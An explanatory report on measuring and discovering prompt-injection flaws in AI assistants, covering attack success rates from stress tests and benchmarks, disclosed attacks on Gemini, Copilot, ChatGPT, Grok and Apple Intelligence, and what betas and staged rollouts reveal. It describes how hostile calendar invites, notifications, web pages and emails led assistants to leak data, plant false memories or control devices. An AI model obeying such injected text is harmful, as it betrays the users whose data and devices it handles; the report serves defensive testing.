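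However, how much an adaptive test reveals depends on the strength of its attacker, as Anthropic's September 2026 report shows clearly. Gray Swan trained Shade, its automated attacker, on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it against newer models in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. It later trained a stronger version for longer, on more varied attacks, and repeated the test. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded against models with thinking on. The probes are an extra safeguard that inspects what a tool returns before the model acts on it.

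| Model | Earlier attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Earlier attacker, with probes | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 2.05% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 2.42% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 0.39% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 0.09% | 15.76% |

With the same scenarios and number of attempts, the stronger attacker raised the success rate against Opus 5 without probes from under 3% to over 90%. Opus 5 had resisted the earlier attacker better than Fable 5.1 did, but it did worse than Fable 5.1 against the stronger one. A developer who had chosen between the two models based on the earlier results would have had good reason to reconsider a few months later.

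The success rate also depends on whether it is measured per attempt or per scenario. With the probes on, the stronger attacker succeeded in 12.80% of its attempts against Fable 5.1, but it succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. The per-attempt rate is more relevant when an attacker has one chance, while the per-scenario rate is a better guide when the attacker can keep trying.

An attack success rate can also include another model's failures. In the stronger attacker's test without probes, Anthropic's classifiers diverted about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to one. Those requests were not a random sample, because the classifiers had already removed the ones that looked most like hacking. The 56.87% figure is therefore a poor measure of Fable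 5.1 itself, though it describes what a customer without the probes would get.

Anthropic regards the test as a stress test, not a forecast, because Shade trained on the same scenarios it was scored on. Real attackers usually don't know a product's set-up in such detail, which is a fair reason not to read 56.87% as the danger to an ordinary user. But CAISI's attacks also worked in settings they weren't developed for, so an attacker's ignorance of the details may offer less protection than one would expect.

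### Why companies' rates can't be ranked

Gray Swan's benchmark comes closest to a common test for models from different companies. Its scenarios cover coding, tool use and operating a computer. Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of single attempts, and their chance of at least one success was 0.7% after ten attempts and 1.0% after fifteen. Astra's 8.5%, also after fifteen attempts, was down from 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. (Anthropic has since brought out a newer model, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced in November.)

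Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1 and Astra under different conditions, so their attack success rates don't show that Fable 5.1 is eight times as secure as Astra. It tested Astra with OpenAI's safeguards on. It tested Fable 5.1 with Anthropic's general classifiers, which routed 23% of the runs to older models, but without Anthropic's injection safeguards. The two companies also reported on slightly different sets of attacks, 1,804 for Anthropic and 1,810 for OpenAI.

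How Gray Swan collected the attacks also affects the results. It kept entries from its public competitions that worked against several models. A model that was a target in a competition tends to score worse on the benchmark, because people tailored attacks to it. Anthropic therefore reports only on models that were not targets. This makes the comparison fairer, but it can exclude a model simply because Gray Swan chose it for a competition.

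Most of the remaining models from other companies had attack success rates between 24% and 53% after fifteen attempts. Differences in set-up alone are unlikely to explain such a wide gap, especially since the Claude models ran without their injection safeguards. The gap is reasonable evidence that the Claude models resisted these particular attacks better, but much weaker evidence about finished products, which have their own tools, permissions and safeguards.

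The companies' internal tests can't be used for a ranking because they use different attacks. OpenAI uses GPT-Red's attacks, while Anthropic uses Shade for coding and its own scenarios for the browser. Anthropic based its earlier rates for the Claude for Chrome extension on yet another set. If someone compared OpenAI's 0.2% with the 56.87% from Anthropic's stress test, Astra would appear far more secure than Fable 5.1, but Fable 5.1 has the lower rate on Gray Swan's benchmark. Neither company did anything wrong in choosing its tests, and Anthropic could have left the 56.87% unpublished. A ranking built from such figures would penalise companies for testing their models harder.

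Two scores from AgentDojo, a public test suite, are comparable only if the testers used the same version, attacks and model settings. CAISI repaired several bugs in AgentDojo's tests and added its own tasks. The suite's original paper listed 629 security tests, while *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* counts more than 900 pairings of user and attacker tasks.

### What a low rate still supports

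Rates are most useful for comparing versions of one system under fixed conditions. Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol on Gray Swan's benchmark is good evidence that OpenAI made progress against that kind of attack. A developer can similarly test a filter by running the same attacks on the summariser, with the same number of tries, before and after adding it. The developer should then repeat the test with an attacker that can adapt to the filter, since the filter may stop only the attacks used in the first test.

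A low attack success rate against a large collection of known attacks means that someone who copies an old attack will probably fail. A low rate against a strong adaptive attacker is better evidence of security, because it suggests even a capable attacker would have to spend more time and money.

These rates are the shares of attack attempts that succeeded in tests, not the probability that a user will suffer an attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* makes this point about OpenAI's August 2026 figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about 0.05% for direct attacks and 3.77% for indirect ones in OpenAI's test environments. To estimate the danger in a live product, OpenAI would also need to know how often people attack the product, how good their attacks are and what a hijacked agent could do.

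For an email feature, the number of users an attack reaches matters as much as its success rate. If an attack succeeds 0.1% of the time, sending it to 100,000 users of the summariser would hijack the summaries of 100 of them on average. That average holds even if the successes are not independent, but the results of individual mailings could vary widely. Every copy of the summariser runs the same model, so one wording might fail in every inbox and another might succeed in thousands.

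## Which attack routes does standard testing miss?

An attack success rate covers only the routes that testers tried. Six flaws that outside researchers published between June 2025 and September 2026 show some of the routes still open in AI assistants people were already using: Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Elon Musk's Grok. The disclosures contain little about the companies' own tests, so the reasons for each miss are mostly inferred from the flaw and its fix.

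### Invitations and notifications

The sender of a calendar invitation chooses its text, and an assistant reads that text when the user asks about her day. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, August 2025) describes 14 attacks that used invitations, emails and shared documents to hijack Google Assistant and the web and phone versions of Gemini. The researchers tried them only on their own accounts. The milder attacks produced spam or deleted calendar events. Others sent the user's emails to the attacker, streamed video from her phone or opened the windows of a flat with connected appliances. The attacker needed only the user's email address, and she usually triggered the attack by asking an ordinary question about her meetings or mail.

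The tests that Shi and colleagues ran at Google included a shared calendar event, but Google may have left the calendar off its list of inputs until Nassi and colleagues reported the flaw in February 2025. Either way, the test would have missed most of what Nassi and colleagues found, because it scored only leaks of private data, not actions such as opening a window.

So the gap may have been in how Google paired inputs with actions. If the email summariser grew into an assistant with five inputs and eight actions, there would be 40 pairs to test. A team that tried every input with the same harmful action would have a complete-looking list of inputs but would have tested only five pairs.

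Google responded by asking users to confirm more of the sensitive actions, handling web addresses more strictly and adding classifiers to detect injected instructions. By 17 August 2025, the security company SafeBreach, where Yair works, had already reported a way round these defences. Nassi and colleagues had proposed a different set. They estimated that getting past it would take AI expertise, a cluster of specialised processors and possibly months of work, but they didn't try to break it.

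SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (June 2026) describes the new route, which is through Android notifications. Gemini's voice assistant can read these out, so anyone who can send the user a WhatsApp, Slack or text message can add text to the model's input. An attacker could then make the assistant deliver a false message in the name of one of the user's real contacts. The attacker didn't have to know the contact's name, so the same attack could be sent to many people. The attacker could also make the assistant control home appliances, start a video call, save false information in its long-term memory and schedule a task to repeat every day.

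Phone notifications were a foreseeable input, since an August 2025 paper by Nassi and colleagues had warned about assistants that process notifications automatically, with Apple Intelligence as the example. Google's earlier repair blocked the attack it was meant for every time Yair tried it, so a regression test built from the calendar attacks would probably have passed. But the repair depended on the user having agreed to an action, and Yair found ways to make her agree without knowing it. Testers who read a transcript might also misjudge what a driver, who only hears the assistant, thinks she is agreeing to.

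Google improved its classifier and confirmed in November 2025 that this stopped the attacks. The company made the change on its own servers, and researchers found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw, according to TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users*.

### Text that a filter and a model read differently

SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reports that Rony Utevsky of the security company Adversa got Grok to leak users' chats and personal information through web content that the model could interpret but a safety filter could not. The flaw was reported in June, but Grok was still leaking data when the article appeared in August, so there was no fix to assess.

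A developer who tests a filter and a model separately can get good scores for both and still miss a prompt injection vulnerability, because neither test covers text that the model can process but the filter can't.

### Memory that outlasts the conversation

Some assistants keep notes about the user from one conversation to the next. In August, Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) showed that a web page could add an attacker's instruction to those notes in Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant. A user who asked for a summary of the page got one that looked normal, but the planted note stayed active in later conversations. In one demonstration, the researchers planted the claim that a known software flaw posed no risk.

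The note remained after the user changed her password and switched to another device. She could delete it in Copilot's memory settings if she knew to look there, although Varonis, a data security company, calls the effect permanent.

Good testing practice may help hide this kind of flaw. Testers prefer to start each attempt from the same clean state, so that earlier attempts don't influence later ones and make the success rate hard to interpret. But this also erases whatever the last attempt left in memory. Suppose the email summariser had a memory, and a hostile message planted a note in it that invoices from a certain supplier are always genuine. That day's summary would be accurate, so testers would record a pass. The harm would come weeks later, when a false invoice arrived in an email that contained no instructions for the model.

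Varonis found two more flaws in the same product, and the set also let an attacker take data from a user's connected accounts after the user clicked a link. Microsoft rated the set 8.8 out of 10 for severity and fixed it on its servers, but how it did so is not known, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot*. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Microsoft limited what a web page can write to memory or only closed the routes Varonis used.

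Other researchers have found similar memory flaws. SafeBreach changed Gemini's long-term memory through notifications. *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a post on the security researcher's blog Embrace The Red, covers separate memory flaws in Copilot that Microsoft has since patched.

### Harmless parts that combine

Aim Security published EchoLeak, its email attack on the workplace version of Copilot, in June 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) examines three protections that should have stopped the attack. A classifier looked for injected instructions, a filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a browser rule limited which sites the answers could load content from. Each had a gap. In the browser rule, it was a service that Microsoft ran and had put on the approved list.

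Most of the functions involved were useful and did no harm alone. Copilot searched the user's mail because she had asked a question, and her software loaded an image because answers can contain images. A tester who checked either function would have seen it work as intended. The damage came from several functions acting together, and the number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of components. Ten components can form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three.

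Microsoft deployed the fix on its servers in May 2025. According to Reddy and Gujral, the fix included stripping certain links and images from external content. They would have preferred a stricter separation, in which Copilot never places mail from outsiders alongside a company's internal documents. They accept that limits on external mail make Copilot less useful, since it may ignore relevant information. The summariser is meant to read mail from outsiders, so a complete ban would leave it little to summarise.

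*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier, similar chain in the same product, which a researcher found in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. Like EchoLeak, it began with an email and ended with data leaving the company, but it required the user to click a link, which EchoLeak did not. In June 2026 Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, a chain of three flaws that were each of little concern alone, according to CPO Magazine's *“SearchLeak” Copilot Vulnerability Chain*. Microsoft had by then fixed three such chains in about two years, so it can't have missed the later ones simply because it had never thought of flaws being combined.

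### Services around the model

ChatGPT runs code in containers, closed-off environments meant to keep each account's work separate. On 8 September 2026, Check Point Research, part of a company that sells security products, reported a hidden channel between the containers of different accounts. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains that the containers couldn't contact one another directly, but all of them could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. One container could leave data there for another to read.

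The attack required the victim to use a prompt or shared conversation from the attacker. In Check Point's demonstration, ChatGPT then took email data from the victim's connected Gmail account and passed it to the attacker's session, while the victim received a normal answer. OpenAI confirmed that it had taken the internal service out of use.

A tester who judged ChatGPT by its answers would have found nothing wrong with this one. A list of the product's AI components might not have helped either, since many companies with no AI products run package services. The attack did use prompt injection, but the more surprising fault was that one account could read what another had written. (A permission flaw in Apple's upgraded Siri was likewise a fault outside the model.)

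The fault may have had consequences beyond the demonstration. medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026) reports Check Point's claim that its demonstration and a break-in at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, both originated in the same internal service. Check Point says it demonstrated the weakness before the activity that led to the break-in.

OpenAI had had trouble keeping files separate in these containers before. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*, an earlier post on the same researcher's blog, showed that custom versions of ChatGPT could read and overwrite each other's files if the same person used them. OpenAI fixed this in May 2024. That flaw was confined to one person's account, whereas the 2026 flaw crossed between accounts.

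### Were the tests too narrow?

A team that tests a feature by typing into the chat box and judging single replies leaves much of the product untested, which would explain most of these cases. This explanation is plausible partly because it is easy to think of a broader test that might have found each flaw.

| Flaw | Test with a fair chance of finding it |
|---|---|
| Gemini, invitations | Pair every input with every action, including actions in other apps |
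| Gemini, notifications | Attack the repaired safeguard in new ways, with users who only hear the assistant |
| Grok, web content | Let an attacker adapt to the filter and the model running together |
| Copilot Personal, memory | Show the assistant a hostile page, then make an unrelated request in a new session |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, EchoLeak | Put a fake secret in the mailbox and monitor every way out |
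| ChatGPT, containers | Try to read one account's data from another account |

Some of these tests are easy to run. An engineer could check the containers with two test accounts, without prompting the model. Monitoring every way data could leave is harder, because testers have to know what those ways are. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) discusses ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool that affected users who had connected it to Gmail. The stolen data left from OpenAI's servers, so someone monitoring the user's browser and computer might have seen nothing.

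But the companies tested more than the chat box. Google planted hostile text in emails and calendar events, and Microsoft had built a classifier for instructions that arrive in outside material. A better explanation for the missed attacks is that Google's published scenarios each cover one input, one goal and one conversation, while most of the six attacks went beyond one of those limits. Some led to an action the test didn't score, and others continued into a later session or reached another account.

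Grok doesn't fit even this version well. A team could have tested the filter on hostile web pages and seen it stop all of them. Those tests would have covered the right route but with too few kinds of attack, which is a general weakness of fixed tests.

SafeBreach instead blames the design of these assistants. As long as one model receives both the system's instructions and the user's side of the conversation, an attacker only has to look legitimate enough to get past the safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, similarly argues that a single flaw underlies four attacks on AI agents that separate teams revealed within ten days in July 2026.

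The design explains why injection is possible, while narrow testing explains why a particular injection reached the public. The notification case supports SafeBreach's view, because Google had closed the old route and a new one brought back almost all the same consequences. The repeated repairs to Copilot also support it. The ChatGPT containers are better evidence for narrow testing, because they would have been able to read each other's data even if the model had perfectly separated instructions from data. A developer has reason to act on both explanations by testing more of the product and assuming that some injections will still get through.

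A company may also have found a flaw but not yet fixed it. *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (Check Point Research, March 2026) describes an earlier flaw that let data reach the internet from a container meant to have no internet access. It adds that OpenAI had already identified the underlying problem internally, but doesn't say when or how. OpenAI finished deploying the fix on 20 February. The Hacker News (2026) reports the fix as following Check Point's disclosure, so a reader would naturally assume that OpenAI had learned of the flaw from outside. Any of the six flaws could have a similar unpublished history.

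### What disclosures leave out

Disclosures record the flaws that testing didn't stop, so they can't show what share of all flaws it stopped. Suppose a company's testers find 95 of 100 calendar flaws and 5 of 10 notification flaws, and outsiders later find the rest. The public record would contain five flaws of each kind, so the two routes would look equally neglected even though testers caught 95% of the calendar flaws and only half of the notification flaws. To compare the routes, an outsider would need the company's internal list of the flaws its testers found.

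The record also depends on where researchers choose to look. All six flaws were in assistants from well-known companies, where a finding is sure to attract attention. Varonis alone disclosed three Copilot flaws in the first eight months of 2026, which could mean Copilot is unusually weak or that Varonis has become good at testing it. An email summariser that a small firm built for its own customers could have the same flaws without their ever being reported in the news.

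Many of those who find these flaws also sell security products or services. Varonis ends its account of the Copilot flaws by offering a product demonstration and a free risk assessment, and SafeBreach invites readers to schedule a talk with one of its specialists. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each acknowledged or repaired what the researchers had reported, so there is no reason to doubt that the flaws existed, but the commercial interest is a reason to be careful about how typical or serious they were. An attack that physically opens a window makes a more memorable demonstration than one that produces a misleading summary, even if misleading summaries turn out to be the more common harm.

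The companies have the opposite incentive. In its statement on the calendar research, Google called the techniques theoretical, although Nassi and colleagues had carried them out on working Gemini products.

Severity ratings can differ between raters and may not account for how often an attack works. Microsoft scored EchoLeak at 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave the same flaw 7.5. Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high or critical, using a method adapted from a car security standard. For each attack, they combined the worst of four kinds of harm with a likelihood score, which averaged six marks for factors such as the equipment and expertise an attacker would need. None of the six was the attack's success rate, so an attack that worked one time in fifty could have received the same rating as one that worked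 every time.

There is little evidence about how often criminals use these routes. Varonis saw no exploitation of its Copilot findings, but this is weak reassurance in the memory case, because the company also says that a planted note leaves nothing that security tools would flag. Attackers are trying something similar. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the security company Barracuda had found real phishing emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants. The discovery doesn't show that such attacks succeed, and the instructions arrived by ordinary email, the input that developers of mail features already have most reason to test.

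## What do public betas and staged rollouts bring to light?

Outsiders found the six flaws in Gemini, Copilot, ChatGPT and Grok after people had started relying on those assistants. A beta lets outsiders look earlier, while the company can still change the product and fewer people depend on it. Of three flaws in Apple's software, outsiders found two during betas and the third when apps using the affected model were already on sale.

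### A rewriting tool that answered questions

In the summer of 2024, Apple gave developers the first beta of macOS 15.1, which contained early parts of Apple Intelligence, the company's set of AI features. A Reddit user looked through the installed files and found what appeared to be Apple's system prompts in readable form. According to MacRumors' *Apple's Hidden AI Prompts Discovered in macOS Beta*, the prompts covered several features, including one that helps draft replies in Apple Mail and one that makes video stories from a user's photos.

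In *macOS 15.1 Beta 1*, Willison (2024) wrote that he had wondered whether Apple had done anything special to protect against prompt injection. The prompts looked "pretty susceptible" to him, especially one used to have a model judge whether a picture request was safe.

The developer Evan Zhou tried prompt injection on Rewrite, a tool that improves the wording of a user's text. The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence in MacOS 15.1 Beta 1 is vulnerable* reports that a simple attempt failed. Using the templates, Zhou then got the tool to answer arbitrary requests instead of rewriting them. Apple's protection could therefore pass a test that used only the simplest known attacks, and The Decoder credited the company with making injection relatively difficult.

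The attack harmed nobody else because Zhou was both attacker and user. He wrote the text, ran the tool on his own Mac and read the result, which makes this a direct injection. Rewrite had no access to anyone else's data and could only return text to the person who asked for it. A stranger could in principle send someone a hostile passage and hope they ran Rewrite on it, but the recipient would probably notice that the result was not a rewrite and discard it.

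Even so, the beta showed that once a feature runs on thousands of users' own computers, some of those users will read its files. The email summariser's developer should assume that attackers will have the system prompt from the first day of a beta, and should give it to the company's own testers too. The same weakness would matter far more in a tool that could take actions or that read other people's text.

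### An app that could answer for the user

Sullivan (2026) explains in *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence* that Siri AI, the upgraded assistant Apple had delayed in 2025, needs deep access to personal data that Apple had walled off for years. It uses this access to carry out tasks across apps. For instance, Siri AI can send a photo through a messaging app that has no access to the user's photo library. It asks the user for consent before it passes on personal information.

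*Hey Siri, wer hat Ja gesagt?* (Ben, 2026), an article on the German news site ifun.de, describes what Guilherme Rambo, a security researcher who also writes software for Apple devices, found during the macOS 27 beta. An app could send Siri AI a request as though it came from the user and, when Siri AI asked for consent, give that too. In Rambo's demonstrations, an app built for the purpose obtained private photos and location data, and unlocked a door whose lock was controlled by Apple's home software.

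Rambo reported the flaw on 31 July 2026, and Apple fixed it while the beta was still running. Apple's security notes for macOS 27 list it as CVE-2026-43736, its number in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. On 14 September, 45 days after the report, Apple (2026) announced that Siri AI was starting to roll out with the finished system. Rambo published his account, *Hey Siri, who said yes?*, in December.

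The cause was a faulty permission check, a conventional software error. The effect was nearly the same as that of a prompt injection, because the assistant followed an instruction that came from neither the user nor the developer. The difference is that Siri AI received the app's words as the user's own, so even a model that always put the user's instructions above everything in her emails would have obeyed.

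Security engineers call this kind of fault a confused deputy. A program that lacks a permission gets a more powerful program to use that permission on its behalf. Training Siri AI's model on thousands of injection attacks would probably not have helped, but correcting the check removed the fault. An engineer could also easily test the repair by writing an app with no permissions, having it send a request and a "yes", and seeing whether Siri AI accepted them.

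The flaw also shows that confirmation prompts, which many developers use as the last protection against injection, can fail. Yair's notification attack on Gemini got users to agree to actions without realising it, and Rambo's attack did not require the user to agree at all. A confirmation prompt protects users only if the system can verify that the answer came from them.

The danger was limited because an attacker would first have had to get a malicious app onto the victim's Mac, which is harder than sending an email. Ben also points out that Rambo's post doesn't show that the attack worked on an iPhone.

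A developer beta was a good place to find this flaw because its users are professional app developers. They know which requests the system should refuse, and they can build a test app in an afternoon. Apple also had an established procedure for fixing the flaw once it knew about it. Mendes (2026), in *macOS 27 Golden Gate, macOS Tahoe 26.7, and macOS Sequoia 15.8*, counted more than 200 vulnerabilities that Apple fixed in the three versions of macOS it released that September day.

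### A flaw found after the apps were on sale

Apple's devices also contain a small language model that outside apps can use through the operating system. RSAC, which runs a large annual security conference, bypassed both the filters around this model and the model's own safeguards. RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* reports that this attack, mentioned earlier, succeeded in 76 of 100 tests. The researchers told Apple on 15 October 2025, and Apple hardened the affected systems in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4. RSAC has seen no evidence that attackers used the flaw.

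RSAC estimated that between 100,000 and more than 1 million people were already using apps built on the model when it found the vulnerability. It had no download figures, so it estimated each app's customers by dividing the number of reviews in Apple's App Store by the share of customers who write one. RSAC assumed that this share was between 0.5% and 5%, which makes the highest estimate for any app ten times the lowest and accounts for most of the width of the overall range. It then tried to count only downloads recent enough to include the AI features.

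The estimate covers only apps that Apple had showcased, so the true number of users may have been higher. The number in real danger was probably much lower, because an outsider would have to get text into one of these apps, and the app would need access to something worth stealing or changing. RSAC names a fitness app and a video editor as examples of what an attacker might have reached, but the result it shows is a rude message to the user.

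| | Rewrite, macOS 15.1 beta | Siri AI, macOS 27 beta | Apple's on-device model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the hostile text | The user | An app on her Mac | Anyone whose text reached an app using the model |
| Worst likely result | An answer instead of a rewrite | Stolen photos, an unlocked door | Misuse of any data the app could reach |
| Where the fault was | Model and prompt | Permission check | Model and filters |
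| Who had the software | Beta testers | Beta testers | 100,000 to over 1 million app users |

Of the three flaws, the one in Siri AI had the most alarming consequences, but it may have done the least damage for its severity because Apple fixed it before ordinary customers had the feature. Users of the on-device model, by contrast, stayed exposed until they installed the update. Until then, RSAC could suggest little beyond avoiding apps that combined the model with sensitive data.

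In the third case, Apple put iOS 26 through a series of betas in the summer of 2025, and RSAC still found the flaw that autumn. A beta gives outsiders a chance to find a flaw, but somebody with the right skills has to take an interest at the right time.

### What a small release can measure

A beta exposes the feature to real material that no test team would think to write, which is most useful for measuring false alarms. Suppose the email summariser has a filter that flags suspected injections, and it goes to 1,000 people who each receive 50 messages a day. If the filter wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless messages, it will produce about 50 false alarms a day. Within a week, the team would have hundreds of examples, perhaps newsletters that tell readers to click something or colleagues' emails full of instructions.

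Attacks are another matter. Suppose that one message in 100,000 contains an injection. The 1,000 users would then receive one every two days on average. If the filter catches 90% of them, an injection gets past it only once in 20 days. If the model obeys one in ten of those, the beta will produce a successful hijacking about once in 200 days. The chance of seeing none at all in a month is

P(no hijacking in 30 days) = e^(−30/200) ≈ 86%

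A month without an incident would therefore be very weak evidence that the feature is secure. With a million users and the same rates, the feature would be hijacked five times a day. These rates are invented, and real ones could be far higher or lower, but whenever attacks are rare, a small release will measure them poorly, even if it measures common events well.

The filter's warnings would also be hard to use as evidence. On the same assumptions, fewer than one in 100 would be about a real attack. To find the real attacks, someone would have to read the flagged messages, which are the testers' private mail.

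Usage data can also show whether a safeguard that depends on people is working. If the summariser asks for approval before it sends anything, the team can measure how often beta testers approve and how long they take. If almost all of them approve within a second, they are probably not reading the question. Testers employed to look for attacks would pay much closer attention, so their results would make the confirmation look more effective than it is.

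The most dependable benefit of a staged rollout is limiting how many people a flaw can reach. If only 1% of the summariser's users had the feature, the mailing in the earlier example would hijack one summary on average instead of 100. The limit applies even if nobody in the first group is looking for attacks.

But the company has to notice the damage before it widens the release, and some harm appears late, as with the note that a web page could plant in Copilot's memory. If each stage lasts two weeks and a planted note does its damage after six, the feature could reach everyone before the first complaint. A developer could lengthen the stages for features that have a memory, or inspect at the end of each stage what testers' assistants have stored.

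The developer also has to be able to stop the feature. A company that runs its model on its own servers can usually change or disable it for everyone at once, as Google did when it improved Gemini's classifier. Software on the user's device is slower to repair because some people put off updates for months. The summariser's developer could prepare for this by building in a way to turn off mail sending remotely and testing it during the beta.

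Fixing a flaw first in a beta can leave users of the released version exposed. TidBITS's *Apple Backpatches Beta Security Fixes into macOS 26.6.2* (2026) reports that Apple released four updates in August to bring fixes from its version 27 betas to older systems. The update to macOS 26 alone fixed 29 vulnerabilities. Until it arrived, beta users had protections that macOS 26 users lacked. Attackers can also compare successive betas to find what a company has fixed, then look for the same flaw in the released version. This risk was probably small for Siri AI's flaw, which was in a new feature, but a fix to a shared component should reach all supported versions quickly.

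### Anthropic's year-long rollout in Chrome

Anthropic took about a year to bring its browser agent from a small pilot to general release. The agent, first called Claude for Chrome and later Claude in Chrome, is an extension that lets Claude read web pages, click and fill in forms. Anthropic's staff used early versions to manage calendars, draft email replies and handle routine expense reports. In August 2025 Anthropic offered 1,000 places in the pilot to subscribers to its Max plan, who could apply through a waitlist. The company said then that it still had vulnerabilities to fix before general release.

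Those vulnerabilities were serious. BGR's *Anthropic Just Launched A Claude Agent For The Chrome Browser* reports that Anthropic had run 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. In one case, a malicious email got Claude to delete messages from the user's inbox. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them. New safeguards reduced the success rate of a separate set of browser-specific attacks from 35.7% to zero.

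Willison (2025) called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and struggled to see how releasing such an agent could be a good idea. He also noted that the figure came from autonomous mode, in which the extension acts without human intervention. Anthropic advised against that mode. By default, pilot users decided which sites Claude could access, and Claude asked them to confirm certain actions. The danger in an ordinary session was therefore probably lower than in the tests, though how much lower depends on how carefully people read the confirmations.

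The 11.2% figure is also imprecise. With 123 cases, its 95% interval runs from about 7% to 18%, and it may be wider because several cases shared each scenario and were probably not independent. Even so, the improvement from 23.6% is unlikely to be due to chance.

Anthropic widened access as its published rates fell.

| Stage | Who could use the extension | Rate Anthropic published |
|---|---|---|
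| Pilot, August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | 11.2% with safeguards, in autonomous mode |
| Beta, November 2025 | All Max subscribers | About 1%, with Claude Opus 4.5 |
| General release, August 2026 | General availability | Under 0.08%, with Claude Opus 4.8 |

The rate fell by a factor of about 140 from the first row to the last, but Anthropic changed its tests as well as its models and safeguards, so the figures don't show that its defenses improved that much. The last figure, from Anthropic's safety advice to users, comes from internal tests that combine attack techniques already known to work. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a rate of zero for a later model, Claude Opus 5, on a different test of 129 browser scenarios. By the rule for clean results, that zero rules out only success rates above roughly 2.3%, if each scenario counts once.

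A determined attacker may be able to succeed much more often than Anthropic's 1% figure indicates. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks in which a single attempt against the same model succeeded 4.7% of the time. The chance of success rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. The benchmark did not test the Chrome extension, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's rate. Anthropic itself described that rate as a meaningful risk when it opened the extension to all Max subscribers.

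Anthropic wrote that its improvements in resisting prompt injection had informed its decision to widen access. This is a sensible way to run a rollout because the next stage depends on evidence instead of a date. It would be stronger if, before each stage, a company published the highest attack success rate it would accept. Without that, outsiders can see that the rate fell but not whether a higher rate would have delayed the release.

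It is harder to tell how much the pilot users contributed. All the rates in the table come from Anthropic's own tests, which the company could have run without giving the extension to anyone. The rates don't show how many attacks the 1,000 subscribers encountered or which flaws their use exposed. Real browsing may have given Anthropic valuable examples of unusual pages and needless warnings. But better models and safeguards could explain the whole improvement, and the published figures can't separate these causes.

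The extension's safeguards also changed between the stages. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* explains that when a probe detects a likely attack in a web page, it warns Claude to treat the content with suspicion and, if necessary, check with the user. Anthropic introduced the probes with Opus 4.5 and later extended them to more kinds of attack. It also added a check on Claude's actions before they run.

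That second check now does some of the work users did in the pilot, when the default setting kept them much more closely involved. The side panel for Cowork, an Anthropic product for office tasks, now approves actions automatically by default. Claude carries out those it assesses as lower-risk and stops at anything that looks unsafe. Whatever Anthropic learned in 2025 about how people respond to confirmation requests applies less well to this product because it makes fewer of them.

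### Windows features that start switched off

In November 2025 Microsoft put experimental agent features into preview builds of Windows 11, the unfinished versions it gives to volunteers. Even there, the features were off by default, and only an administrator of the computer could turn them on. Agents ran under accounts separate from the user's and had access to a limited set of folders, such as Documents and Downloads. Microsoft warned that hostile content in a document or on the screen could override an agent's instructions.

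Under this arrangement, installing a preview was not enough to get the agents. It also made the testers less typical, since people who install unfinished versions of Windows and then look for an experimental setting probably know more about computers than most. If they avoid a trap, that is weak evidence that an ordinary office worker would.

Not everyone affected necessarily agreed, because when an administrator turned the setting on, it applied to all the accounts on that computer. One person on a shared family computer could therefore make the features available to everyone else. A developer who relies on testers' consent should ask each user for it. Even then, the people those users correspond with will not have consented.

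### How good are beta testers at finding injection flaws?

Most people join a beta to try new features, and very few of them attack anything. In June 2026, some Mac users found a way to skip Apple's waitlist for the Siri AI beta. Jones (2026) reported in *Hack to skip the Siri AI waitlist no longer works* that the trick had stopped working by 23 June, though there seemed to be another. These users had technical skill and enthusiasm, and they used both to get the assistant sooner. The episode also shows that a company may have less control over the size of its first group of users than it expects.

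The number of testers is therefore a poor guide to how thoroughly a feature has been tested in beta. A million people asking for summaries of their mail may reveal less about injection than one researcher who spends a week trying to attack the feature. For example, a user who asked Siri AI ordinary questions all summer would never have come across the flaw Rambo found. Apple pays bonuses for flaws that researchers find in beta software, which gives skilled outsiders a reason to look early.

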